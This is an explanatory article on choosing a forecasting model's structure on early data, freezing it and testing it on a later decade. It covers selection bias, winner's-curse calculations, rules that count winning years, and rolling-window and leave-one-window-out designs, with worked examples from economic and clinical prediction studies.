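# Choosing a forecasting structure on early data and testing it on a later decade

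## What does it mean to choose a structure on early data and test it on later data?

To choose a structure on early data and test it on later data, a forecaster picks a model's structure using one stretch of the record, fixes it, and then measures its accuracy on a later stretch that had no influence on the choice. The structure is the set of discrete choices that define a forecasting model: which series share a model, which variables enter it, how many past values (lags) it uses, and what type of model it is. The coefficients are the numbers that a fitting procedure computes once the structure is set. Both the structure and the coefficients come from past data and can fit that data better than they will fit future data. The purpose of the later test is to find out how well the structure itself forecasts.

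### Thirty-six series and five partitions

Suppose an analyst has 36 quarterly series that run from 2005 to 2024: 12 interest rates and prices, the investment rates of 12 technology firms, and those of 12 energy firms. The task each quarter is to forecast the next value of every series. A very simple model will do:

ŷ(t+1) = m + ρ · (y(t) − m)

Here y(t) is the latest value, ŷ(t+1) is the forecast for the next quarter, m is the series' average, and ρ (rho) is persistence, the share of today's departure from the average that should remain next quarter.

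The analyst can estimate a single ρ from all 36 series, which gives a global model, or a separate ρ for each group of series, which gives several local models. A partition divides the series into non-overlapping groups, called blocks. If the three kinds of series stay whole, the candidate set contains five partitions: all three kinds in one block, each kind in its own block, or any one kind on its own with the other two merged. The choice of partition is a choice of structure, and the value of ρ in each block is a coefficient.

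Pooling and splitting both have drawbacks. Suppose the interest rates and prices have a persistence of 0.9 and the firms 0.6. A common estimate would be near 0.7, so if a rate is one point above its average, the global model would forecast it to be 0.7 points above average next quarter, when the correct forecast is 0.9. Three local models avoid that error, but each has a third of the data (240 observations instead of 720 over five years), so its coefficient is noisier.

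Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung (2025), in *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting*, faced this decision with electricity demand across Alberta's transmission grid, which serves homes, businesses and industrial plants. They point out that when a panel contains distinct groups, the series in one group may improve forecasts within that group but worsen them elsewhere. In their tests, global models that average past values, such as decision trees, consistently beat local ones, while global linear regressions and neural networks often needed the loads sorted into clusters first. *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* (2023) similarly notes that global models have had lower overall error than local ones on several datasets but ignore any homogeneous groups in the data. Neither pooling nor splitting is always better, so the analyst has to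 look at the record to decide.

(Usage varies a little. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, reserve "local model" for a model of one series. With groups in play the wider sense is handier: a local model belongs to one block, whether the block holds one series or twenty.)

### Three jobs for one record

The analyst needs the same 80 quarters to estimate coefficients, choose among the five partitions, and measure the accuracy of the result. In machine learning, the data used for these steps are called the training set, validation set and test set, respectively. The partition that performs best on a stretch of data does so partly because it suits the accidents of that stretch, so its accuracy there overstates its accuracy elsewhere. Statisticians call the size of this overstatement selection bias. Data used to choose a partition therefore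 cannot give a fair measure of its accuracy.

With unordered data, such as a survey of unrelated households, the analyst could assign observations to the three jobs at random. This doesn't work for a time series, because neighbouring dates resemble each other and random assignment puts near-copies of the test observations into the training set. This is called leakage. *Backtesting and Time Series Validation*, a teaching chapter, gives an example using daily air quality in Los Angeles, where a random split puts the days before and after a June test day into the training set.

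In that example, though, the accuracy score (R², explained below) was 0.664 with the random split and 0.686 with the split by date, so the leak did not make the model look more accurate. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) provide better evidence for keeping to date order. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, they compared ways of estimating a model's future error on 62 real-world series, and the most accurate estimates came from methods that always test on later data than they train on. Order mattered less on artificial series whose statistical properties never change, and they judged cross-validation, in which each block of data serves in turn as the test set, usable for those series.

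Another, simpler reason is that a forecaster at the end of 2014 does not have the data for 2016. This applies to choosing the structure as much as to estimating the coefficients. If the best partition can be recognised only from the 2016 data, a forecaster in 2014 could not have chosen it, and so could not have obtained its accuracy in 2016.

### From forecast errors to a gain

Hewamalage and colleagues define the forecast origin as the last known data point. The analyst forecasts from that date, and the model may not use any later data. In a fixed-origin evaluation, the analyst makes all the forecasts from one date. In a rolling-origin evaluation, the analyst trains the model on the data up to the origin, forecasts the next few observations, moves the origin forward, and repeats (Zanotti, 2025, *The cost of ensembling*).

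The training window is the data used to estimate the coefficients at each origin. An expanding window starts at a fixed date and grows as new quarters arrive, while a rolling window keeps a fixed length, such as the latest five years, by dropping the oldest quarters. (The origin is also said to "roll" forward, but it does so with either kind of window.) Zanotti notes that most practitioners prefer the expanding window, especially for short series, because it uses all the available data. *Forecasting and Model Evaluation*, a set of lecture notes, recommends a rolling window where old data have become less relevant.

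The choice and the test both take place after the later data already exist, so econometricians call this a pseudo-out-of-sample test. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010), an overview of the field, uses this term.

The forecasts then need a score. A test window is one unit of the evaluation, for instance a calendar year, which for 36 quarterly series contains 144 forecasts. For each forecast the analyst takes the difference between the actual value y and the forecast ŷ, squares it, and adds up the squares over the window. The out-of-sample R² compares this sum with a second one:

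R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

*Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (Roshka, 2026) uses a version in which ȳ is the average of the series over the test window itself. Perfect forecasts score 1. A score of 0 means that the model did no better than forecasting each series' average for the year in every quarter. That is a fairly demanding standard, since nobody knows the average until the year is over. Scores can also fall below 0.

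The gain, Δ, is the R² of the chosen structure minus the R² of a benchmark on the same test window. For example, an invented series has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the four quarters of 2015. Its average is 5, and the squared distances from that average are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which sum to 20. The benchmark is a global model that forecast 4, 4, 4 and 8. Its squared errors are 4, 0, 4 and 0, which sum to 8, so its R² is 1 − 8/20 = 0.60. The chosen structure is a local model that forecast 3, 4, 4 and 7. Its squared errors are 1, 0, 4 and 1, which sum to 6, so its R² is 0.70. The gain for 2015 is therefore +0.10.

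| Test year | Squared distance from average | Squared error, global | Squared error, local | R², global | R², local | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 20 | 8 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 2016 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 2017 | 50 | 10 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The average of the three yearly gains is +0.033. But if the analyst sums each column over the three years before computing R², the global model scores 1 − 23/80 = 0.7125, the local model scores 1 − 25/80 = 0.6875, and the gain is −0.025. Averaging by year gives a quiet year like 2016 the same weight as a turbulent one, while summing first lets the turbulent year dominate. Both methods are valid, but a reader needs to know which one produced a published Δ.

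The choice of ȳ matters too. Some authors use the average over the training window, which a forecaster could have known at the time. Roshka reports the same comparison as +0.047 with the test-window average and +0.067 with the training average. Within a single window, the choice can change the size of the difference but not its sign, because both models share the denominator.

R² levels from different windows are hardly comparable. In the Los Angeles example, the model's typical error in March 2023 was 6.8 index points, the smallest of any month that year, but its R² was −0.607, the worst, because March was calm and there was little variation to explain. In August the typical error was 23.8 points and the R² was 0.609, the best. For this reason, Δ always compares two models on identical windows.

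Whether a model shows a gain also depends on the benchmark and the error measure. Over the whole of 2023, the Los Angeles model's R² was 0.024 higher than that of the simplest forecast, "the same as yesterday", but its average absolute error was also higher, at 16.4 points against 16.1. An analyst who chooses the benchmark and error measure after seeing such results has used the test data to make another choice.

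### Two ways to split twenty years

An ordinary train/test split in machine learning means fitting a model on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. The middle column below shows how that might look for the 36 series. The right-hand column adds a separate period for choosing the structure.

| Dates | Ordinary train/test split | Split with a frozen choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | Fit the coefficients of all five partitions | Fit the coefficients of all five partitions |
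| 2010–2014 | Go on fitting the coefficients | Forecast with all five and pick the most accurate |
| End of 2014 | Stop fitting | Fix the partition |
| 2015–2024 | Forecast with all five, pick the most accurate, report its score | Forecast with the fixed partition and the benchmark, report Δ |

The ordinary split protects against overfitted coefficients. If a partition has a separate ρ for every block and those values fit the noise of 2005–2014, its forecasts for the next decade will be poor, and so will its score. The analyst used no test years to estimate the coefficients of the five models, but picked the partition because it did well in 2015–2024 and then reported its performance over those same years.

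In the right-hand column, 2010–2014 is the selection period and 2015–2024 is the held-out period. "Freezing" means fixing the partition before computing any held-out result. Only the structure is frozen, so at each forecast origin after 2014 the analyst may re-estimate ρ from the data available by then, as a working forecaster would. Roshka split the record at these dates for a partition of 93 economic series.

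The statistician Chris Chatfield described the fault in the middle column in 2000, in a list of ways to "improve" forecasts unfairly that *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* reproduces. The list has three entries:

- Fit the model to all the data, including the test set.
- Fit several models to the training set, choose the one that best forecasts the test set, and then present its forecasts of that same test set.
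- Feed the model values of explanatory variables that nobody would have known at the forecast origin. An insurer who forecasts next week's claims from next week's recorded rainfall does this.

An ordinary train/test split prevents an analyst from fitting a model to the test set, but not from choosing the model that does best on it. An honest analyst can do this without noticing, because the coefficients behind each forecast were estimated only on earlier data. The lecture notes recommend testing the chosen model on a further stretch of the same series that was not used to specify, estimate or select it. They call this stretch the validation set, a name that in machine learning usually refers to the data used to choose the model. Calling the data used for the choice the "selection period" and the final stretch the "held-out period" avoids the confusion.

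### Where the practice comes from

The idea of choosing a forecasting method by the accuracy of its forecasts, rather than its fit to past data, is decades old. *Sliding simulation* (Makridakis, 1990) proposed running several methods in parallel and selecting among them by out-of-sample accuracy, separately for each forecast horizon. On 111 series from the M-Competition, an earlier forecasting contest, this approach beat the contest's best method by a large margin.

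Ten years later, Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, reviewed how to design the tests. Tashman observed that researchers had argued about which series and error measures to use but had not formally analysed how to carry out an out-of-sample test, which made studies hard to replicate and compare. The review covered where to split the series, whether to use fixed or rolling origins and fixed or rolling windows, and whether to use one test period or several. For individual series, Tashman recommended rolling origins, several test periods, and recalibration, which means re-estimating the coefficients as the origin moves. These recommendations describe quite well what happens in the held-out period of a frozen-choice test.

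Medical researchers developed a similar test separately. In 1999 Justice, Covinsky and Berlin warned, in a paper summarised by the US health research agency AHRQ, that systems for predicting patients' outcomes often work only for a single historical period or a single place. In *Prognosis and prognostic research*, Altman, Vergouwe and colleagues (2009) call a test on later patients from the same hospital or hospitals "temporal validation". They rank it between a random split of the original patients and a test in a different hospital. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) keep the term but advise against splitting by date when first developing a model, partly because the split leaves less data for building the model and partly because the older patients may no longer resemble current ones.

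Altman and colleagues discuss a case that is almost a pure test of structure. Researchers studied 1,421 patients who had colorectal surgery in France in 2002 and selected four risk factors for death from many candidates. They then dropped the regression weights and counted how many of the four factors each patient had. The selection looked fragile because so few patients had died, but among 1,049 new patients in 2004, mortality rose with the count much as it had before. A rule for children with acute cough, based on fever and chest signs, failed the same kind of test on a second set of patients.

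Clinical tests fix more of the model than forecasting tests do. Altman and colleagues require the complete model, "both the selected variables and their coefficients", to be fixed because a doctor will apply the formula as published. An economic forecaster refits the model every quarter or year, so a test that kept the 2014 coefficients for a decade would measure a procedure that nobody intends to use.

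## Why does a structure look better in the period in which it was chosen?

A structure that wins a comparison owes its score partly to the accidents of the selection period. To find out how much those accidents are worth, write the gain over that period as

measured gain = true gain + noise

A structure's true gain is its average gain over a very long run of similar years. The noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of s, so if the analyst chooses one structure in advance, its measured gain is right on average. If the analyst instead compares several structures and keeps the one with the highest measured gain, that structure's noise tends to be favourable.

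*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect for decisions in general, where someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated.

### The best of ten worthless candidates

If two candidates have no true gain and the noise in their scores is normal and independent with standard deviation s, the better one still shows a gain of 0.56s on average. The higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. That average is zero in expectation. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2 · s, so the gap averages 1.13s, and half of that is 0.56s.

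For N candidates the calculation needs an integral:

expected best = s · ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The integral is the average winning score, with each possible score x weighted by the chance that one of the N candidates gets it and the other N−1 score less. For ten candidates, the average winning score is 1.54s, all of which is selection bias.

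Many authors use the shortcut s√(2 ln N) instead. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) gives it as a rough upper limit on the inflation. It is much too high for short lists, at 2.15s for ten candidates. The table compares the shortcut with the exact values. Its last two columns convert the exact values into gains in R², assuming that the noise in a single year's gain has a standard deviation of 0.02.

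| Candidates (N) | Expected best | Shortcut √(2 ln N) | Bias in R², 5 yearly windows | Bias in R², 20 yearly windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 1.18s | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 1.79s | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 2.15s | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 2.51s | 3.03s | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 3.72s | 0.029 | 0.014 |

*VST* (2026), a study of automated search for investment signals, uses a closer approximation, which gives 1.57s for ten candidates. Its search covered 852 portfolios. By the same formula, the best of 852 worthless portfolios would score about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. Luck alone would produce fewer than one score above that level on average, but 47 portfolios exceeded it, including all of the top twenty. So luck does not explain the whole result, although the scores of those twenty are still inflated.

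The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 10 to 1,000 candidates only about doubles it. The bias shrinks as the number of test windows increases because s is the noise in an average. If the years are independent, s equals the yearly noise divided by the square root of the number of years, so four times as many years halve the bias. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves this square-root rule for normal noise, even when all candidates face the same observations, as structures tested on the same years do.

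An experiment in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows roughly this pattern. Small language models rewrote their own instructions, and the experiment kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of test questions. After 11 to 20 rounds, the final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on 600 others by 13.6 percentage points with 16 selection questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. Halving the excess with each fourfold increase in selection questions would have given 13.6, 6.8 and 3.4. The match is loose, and the rule does not strictly apply, because the loops reused the same questions in every round.

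*Valuing Winners* (2026) defines the overstatement in three ways, two of which matter here. One compares the winner's score with the true value of the best candidate, and the other compares it with the winner's own true value. Suppose partition A has a true gain of 0.01 and B has a true gain of 0.02, but A scores 0.03 and wins. That score is 0.01 above the best true gain and 0.02 above A's own true gain. Selection bias here means the second figure, because the analyst will go on to use A.

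If one structure is clearly better than the rest, noise rarely changes which one is chosen. De la Pena and colleagues proved that real differences between candidates can only reduce the bias, measured against the best candidate. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the simulated figures in their original article, but the expected disappointment still fell as the differences between the true values grew.

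Selection also distorts confidence intervals. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated 2,000 datasets in which no candidate had any merit, and computed an ordinary 90% interval for each winner. The interval contained the winner's true value less than 1% of the time, compared with 78% when the signal was medium and 89% when it was strong. In another simulation, one candidate had a true value of 4 and all the others zero, with noise of 1. The interval worked well when that candidate won, but never contained the winner's true value when another candidate won.

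### How much of the gain to expect later

Ten worthless candidates are an extreme case. Usually some candidates are better than others, and a high score is then evidence of merit as well as luck. Suppose that true gains are normally distributed across candidates, with an average of zero and a variance of τ² (tau squared). Measured gains then have a variance of τ² + s², and only the τ² part reflects real differences. Bayes' rule gives

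expected true gain = measured gain × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Suppose the yearly noise is again 0.02 and the selection period has five years, so s² = 0.0004/5 = 0.00008. Let τ² be 0.00012, so true gains typically differ from zero by about 0.011. The multiplier is 0.00012/0.00020 = 0.6. If the winning partition's measured gain is +0.025, its expected true gain is +0.015.

This estimate of +0.015 is also the best forecast of the partition's gain over the next ten years, provided those years resemble the first five. The forecast is uncertain because the true gain is uncertain (variance 0.000048) and because the new data will be noisy (variance 0.00004). The combined standard deviation is 0.009, which gives a 95% range from −0.003 to +0.033. An analyst who then measured +0.015 might wrongly conclude that the partition had lost two-fifths of its value.

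N does not appear in this formula, so the multiplier stays the same however many candidates are tried. A longer list tends to produce a higher winning score, and so a larger absolute reduction. The formula holds only if the assumed distribution of true gains is right. If the average candidate is harmful, the formula has to shrink the score towards that negative average instead of zero. With an average of −0.01, the partition that measured +0.025 has an expected true gain of −0.01 + 0.6 × 0.035 = +0.011.

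The analyst can estimate τ² by subtracting s² from the variance of the measured gains across candidates. Hu and Tang did this for their rewrites. With 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage over the other candidates in their round was on average 5.0 points away from their advantage on held-out questions. After shrinking, the difference was 0.6 points. Any single run gave only a rough estimate of τ², though, and ten candidate partitions would too. A blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that Smith and Winkler, and another article a year later, both addressed the problem with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of true values and shrinks each estimate accordingly.

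Selection bias can arise even with a single candidate, if the analyst keeps it only when its measured gain is above zero. Hu and Tang calculate the bias for a harmful change, whose true gain is minus one standard deviation of the noise. It passes about one time in six, and when it does, its measured gain overstates its true gain by 1.53 standard deviations on average, almost the same as the bias from picking the best of ten worthless candidates.

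### Rules that count winning years

Some selection rules depend on how many years a candidate beat the benchmark. Roshka used two such rules to decide which blocks of the 93 series should get a local model. Both required a positive average gain. The exploratory analysis on 2015–2024 also required a block to beat the benchmark in at least 7 of 10 years, and the later frozen choice on 2010–2014 required 4 of 5.

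If a worthless candidate's yearly results are independent and symmetric around zero, each year is a coin toss. Five tosses have 32 equally likely sequences, of which one has five wins and five have four wins, so the candidate passes with probability 6/32, or 18.8%. For ten tosses, 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 176 of the 1,024 sequences have at least seven wins, which is 17.2%. Roshka describes the four-of-five rule as "more aggressive", but against worthless candidates the two are almost equally lenient. (The requirement of a positive average lowers both figures a little.)

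| Share of years the candidate wins in the long run | Passes "at least 4 of 5" | Passes "at least 7 of 10" |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.7% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 17.2% |
| 80% | 73.7% | 87.9% |

The two rules differ more in the last row, where the five-year rule misses about a quarter of the candidates that win 80% of the time and the ten-year rule misses an eighth. The first row matters because a useless grouping may well win fewer than half of the years. Its local models have less data than the global one, and the grouping has no benefit to offset that.

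On average, 1.9 out of ten worthless candidates pass the five-year rule and 1.7 pass the ten-year rule. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 87% under the five-year rule and 85% under the ten-year rule.

A rule that keeps every block that passes can build up more bias than a rule that keeps only the best one. Among ten separate worthless blocks, about five will measure above zero by chance, with an average gain of 0.8s each, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in one block's measured gain. If the gains add up, keeping all five gives the combined partition an apparent gain of about 4s, compared with 1.54s for the best single block.

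### Candidates that overlap or resemble each other

Roshka's ten candidate blocks were not independent, because some shared firms. They were six sectors, two mergers of sectors, a block of macroeconomic and institutional series, and a block of all 82 firms. The technology firms, for example, appear in three blocks. Overlap does not change the average number of worthless candidates that pass, because each still has the same chance. It does make them more likely to pass or fail together. In the extreme case of ten copies of one worthless candidate, all ten pass the four-of-five rule 18.8% of the time and otherwise none do.

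Blocks with no series in common can also pass together, because they share the same years and the same benchmark. If the global model forecasts badly in one year, most local models will beat it that year.

A count of passes is hard to interpret when the candidates overlap. On 2015–2024, five of Roshka's ten blocks passed, meaning that they had a positive average gain and won at least seven years. Ten independent worthless candidates would produce five or more passes less than 2% of the time. But four of the five blocks overlap, since the block of all firms contains the technology block, the merged technology and healthcare block, and the diversified block. The true probability of five or more passes from worthless blocks is therefore higher, but the count alone isn't enough to determine by how much.

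Choosing the best candidate inflates the winning gain less when the candidates resemble one another. If the noise of every pair of candidates has a correlation of r, the expected best of N worthless candidates is multiplied by √(1 − r). With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.75, it is 0.77s instead of 1.54s. The shared noise moves all the scores up or down together, so it does not affect which candidate wins, but it remains in the winner's score. If the whole list had a lucky five years, the winner's score includes that luck.

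A typical case is nested structures, where one candidate is a small extension of another. Two partitions that differ only in whether energy firms have their own block make similar or identical forecasts for most other series. If the benchmark is nearly the same model too, most of the errors cancel in the gain and s itself is small. The bias is then smaller, but choosing well usually improves the forecasts less.

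*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to explain why researchers could reuse popular image-recognition tests for years with little sign of overfitting. It compares 66 models on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. If two models are right and wrong on nearly all the same images, one is unlikely to get a very lucky score unless the other does too. The paper calculates that this similarity let researchers test about four times as many models with the same guarantee of how accurate the scores were.

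*Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (2019) cites a list of factors that govern the bias in trading strategies: the length of the history, the number of strategies, their correlation, the spread of true effects, and outliers. In a five-year selection period, one outlier year can determine the average.

### Why cross-validating the coefficients does not remove the bias

Keeping the candidate with the highest score biases that score upward, even though each score comes from data that wasn't used to fit the candidate's coefficients. Like the ordinary train/test split, scoring on separate data guards only against overfitted coefficients. It makes the noise in each candidate's gain average zero, which the calculation for ten worthless candidates already assumed.

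Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that low variance in a cross-validation score is at least as important as a lack of bias, because a search over models can overfit the noise in the score just as a model can overfit its training data. Any leak of future information adds to the problem because, as Li points out, the search will favour whichever candidate exploits the leak best.

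Validation has to include the choice of structure. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook section, explains that if an analyst selects variables before cross-validating, the resampling doesn't capture how much the selection varies from sample to sample, so it can't measure the effect of the selection.

For each test year from 2015 to 2024, Roshka repeated the choice among ten candidate blocks using only the other nine years. The procedure picked the same three blocks every time, so the gain stayed at +0.047. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because any two of the ten selections share eight of their nine years. Roshka concedes that the procedure did not repeat the earlier decision to consider those ten candidates. The list could have grouped firms by size or location instead.

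### Candidates that nobody counted

N in these formulas is the number of structures that had a chance of being chosen, which is often more than a study reports. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) describes how the extra ones arise in trading. An analyst sees a loss in a backtest, a simulated run of a strategy on past data, and adds a stop-loss rule or changes the amount of borrowing. The next backtest looks better. Each revision adds to N, even if the analyst reports only one strategy.

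Data definitions and test designs can also make a structure look better in the period in which it was chosen. *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (2026), a study of electricity forecasts, fixed its inputs before the main runs and saved digital fingerprints of them. The paper still describes the study as exploratory, because it chose its four test windows after seeing pilot results.

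Roshka reports an unusually full list of the trials that preceded local blocks: 12 forecasting models, 10 ways of predicting how the panel's common factors would shift, 7 definitions of the target and 5 rules for switching part of the model off. It is unclear how the number of factors per local block was chosen. The text describes it as a default fixed before the evaluation and the grid of alternatives as computed only afterwards, but the appendix lists a grid search as the source of the value.

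Adding those 34 variants to the ten blocks would raise N from 10 to 44, and the expected best of N independent worthless candidates from 1.54s to about 2.2s. This is only a rough guide, since many of the variants resemble each other and they did not all compete for the same choice. Because the bias grows slowly with N, a moderate miscount has a limited effect. But an analyst who has worked with a dataset for years cannot say whether N is 40 or 4,000, and corrections based on N require knowing it. A test on later years can be done without knowing N, as long as none of the trials, reported or not, used those years.

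## How does a rolling-window test with a frozen choice work, step by step?

A rolling-window test with a frozen choice makes two passes over the record: one over the selection period to choose a structure, and one over the held-out period to measure it. Take the 36 quarterly series and five partitions of the opening example, with 2010–2014 as the selection period and 2015–2024 as the held-out period. (A later freeze would give a steadier choice but fewer years to test it.) The steps are:

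1. Write down the candidate set, the benchmark, the error measure and the selection rule. Here the candidates are the five partitions, the benchmark is the global model, the error measure is yearly R², and the rule is to take the partition with the highest average gain over the five years. The rule also needs a way to break ties and an instruction for the case where no partition beats the benchmark (keep the global model).
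2. Forecast through the selection period with every candidate. At the end of 2009, estimate each partition's coefficients on 2005–2009 and forecast the first quarter of 2010. Then move the origin forward one quarter, drop the oldest quarter from the training window, re-estimate and forecast again. After 20 origins, each partition has five yearly gains.
3. Apply the rule once.
4. Record the chosen partition in a dated file, together with the code and the data definitions.
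5. Forecast through the held-out period with the chosen partition and the benchmark. Re-estimate the coefficients of both at each of the 40 origins, from the end of 2014 to the third quarter of 2024. At the end of 2015, for example, the training window covers 2011–2015, most of which lies in the selection period.
6. Report the gain for every test window, including the bad ones, and say how the average was computed.

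A rolling-window test has a frozen choice only if the settings are chosen before the evaluation period. *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification* (2026), a study of neural networks that forecast volatility, refitted its models every six observations in strict date order. But for each network, it then picked the setting, out of nine, with the lowest average error over that same evaluation period and reported that error, as the paper discloses. This amounts to running step 5 above for nine candidates and then applying step 3. If the nine settings were equally good and independent, the selection bias would be about 1.5 standard deviations. It is probably smaller here because the settings are so similar.

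*Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) recommends the order used here, which is to choose lags, variables and similar settings on an earlier development period and freeze them before the final rolling period. It also recommends counting excluded origins and missing outcomes. For studies that run in real time, it advises researchers to hash and timestamp each forecast before release. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. In a study of past data, a dated hash can prove that the choice has not changed since that date, but not that the analyst had yet to see the held-out results when making it.

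### When outcomes arrive late

With forecasts one quarter ahead, the selection period can run right up to the freeze, but longer horizons need a gap between the selection and test periods. Suppose the analyst forecasts four quarters ahead and chooses the partition at the end of 2014. The forecast made at the end of 2013 can count towards the choice because its outcome has just become known. The forecasts made at the ends of the first three quarters of 2014 are for quarters of 2015, so the analyst can't score them yet and leaves them out of both periods. The test period starts with the forecast made at the end of 2014, which is the first to use the frozen partition.

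If the horizon is h quarters and the figures come out d quarters late, h + d − 1 origins fall into the gap. A one-quarter delay would raise the number here from three to four.

The same limit applies to the coefficients. A model that links each quarter's value to the value four quarters later can be fitted only to pairs whose later value is already known.

Gaps also matter when an analyst applies the rule repeatedly. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, forecast the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers on a marketplace for field technicians. They forecast six months ahead from origins three months apart, so each forecast period still had three months left when the next choice was due. (Zanotti calls the distance between origins the step size.) To check whether this overlap mattered, they repeated the test with origins six months apart.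 Their selection rule captured 55% of the possible improvement both times.

Some outcomes become known only after an irregular delay. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which dates US recessions, took 11 months to announce that the Great Recession had begun. Michaillat (2026), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, handles this by splitting the data roughly midway between recessions, so that no training period ends during one.

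### Freezing the structure or freezing the rule

In the six steps, the analyst freezes the structure, so the test evaluates one partition. An analyst can instead freeze the rule for choosing the partition and reapply it at every origin, or once a year, to the data available by then. The partition may then change during the held-out period, so the test evaluates the selection procedure. In both designs, the analyst makes every choice using only earlier data.

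The two can disagree. In the invented example below, partition A gives technology firms their own block and partition B gives energy firms theirs. The rule picks the partition with the higher total gain over the previous five years, measured in hundredths of R². From 2010 to 2014, A gained 3, 2, 3, 2 and 2, and B gained 1, 0, 1, 1 and 2.

| Test year | A, previous five years | B, previous five years | Choice if the rule is re-run | Gain of A | Gain of B |
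|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12 | 5 | A | +1 | +2 |
| 2016 | 10 | 6 | A | 0 | +3 |
| 2017 | 8 | 9 | B | −1 | +2 |
| 2018 | 4 | 10 | B | −2 | +3 |
| 2019 | 0 | 12 | B | −1 | +2 |

An analyst who freezes the structure at the end of 2014 uses A in all five years. The gains sum to −3 hundredths of R², an average of −0.006 per year. An analyst who freezes the rule instead uses A for two years and B for three. The gains are then 1 + 0 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 8 hundredths, an average of +0.016 per year.

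The first figure applies to someone who plans to keep one partition for five years, and the second to someone who will choose again every December. A researcher who claims that technology firms form a lasting group also needs the first figure, because the +0.016 comes from a mixture of A and B and doesn't support a claim about either.

The number of past years the rule adds up is part of the rule, so the analyst has to fix it in step 1. If the rule had added up all years since 2010, A would still have led before 2017, by 13 to 10, and the two would have tied before 2018.

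Choosing again also risks a switch caused by noise. If A were the better partition in every year, any switch by a re-run rule would make the forecasts worse. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, measured how re-selection affects accuracy on 47,982 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. The models were forms of exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight, and they differed in whether and how they included a trend and a seasonal pattern. Choosing the form once and only refitting its coefficients over 36 rounds gave errors 0.87% higher than choosing again in every round, but took 6% of the computing time. Choosing again every fourth round was as accurate as choosing every time.

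Katz also tried switching whenever another form had done better on the latest 12 observations by more than a set margin. With the smallest margins, errors were up to 3.4% higher than with re-selection in every round. Katz attributes this partly to selection bias, because the same 12 observations were used both to choose the new form and to measure its advantage. These results cover a single family of models in which the choice of form matters little on average, so they are only a rough guide to how long a partition of a mixed panel will stay useful.

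Islam and Mohammed tested a frozen rule that was already in commercial use. For each customer, it ranks the available methods by their errors at earlier origins and averages the forecasts of the best three. Always using the company's old method gave an average scaled error of 0.946, while the rule gave 0.724. Choosing the best method for each customer and origin with hindsight would have given 0.540, so the rule closed 55% (0.222/0.406) of the gap between the old method and the hindsight choice. No rule could have closed the whole gap, because the method that does best for one customer over six months often does so by luck.

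Using DeepAR, a neural network, for every customer with enough history closed 52% of the gap, so choosing a method separately for each customer added little. The comparison slightly favours DeepAR because Islam and Mohammed picked it for leading the ranking over all the test periods.

### Leave-one-window-out selection

If the record is too short to split, an analyst can choose the structure for each test year using data from all the other years, both earlier and later. This is leave-one-window-out selection, which Roshka applied to ten candidate blocks. Chance results in a year cannot affect which structure is tested on it, and every year can serve as a test. If the years were independent and alike, this would be a fair measure of the selection rule.

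Its weakness is that it uses later years to choose the structure for earlier ones. With test years from 2015 to 2024, the choice for 2015 is based entirely on later years. Each of the ten choices uses the other nine years, and 45 of these 90 uses involve a year later than the one being tested.

For the five test years in the example above, the procedure picks B every time because B beat A in all five. The average gain is +0.024, higher than in either of the other designs. No forecaster could have achieved this gain, because A was ahead by 12 to 5 at the end of 2014. The procedure can produce an unachievable gain like this whenever the advantage moves from one structure to another and stays there.

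Roshka also ran the procedure on a panel of UK and European series with eight test years. It chose the same six of seven candidate blocks each time, and the gain was within 0.0001 of the fixed partition's. Roshka takes this match as confirmation that the test years did not contaminate the selection. As on the US panel, though, a stable choice is enough to keep the gain stable. The result shows that no single year decided the choice, but it does not show whether a forecaster could have made the same choice before the first test year.

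### Testing the selection rule itself

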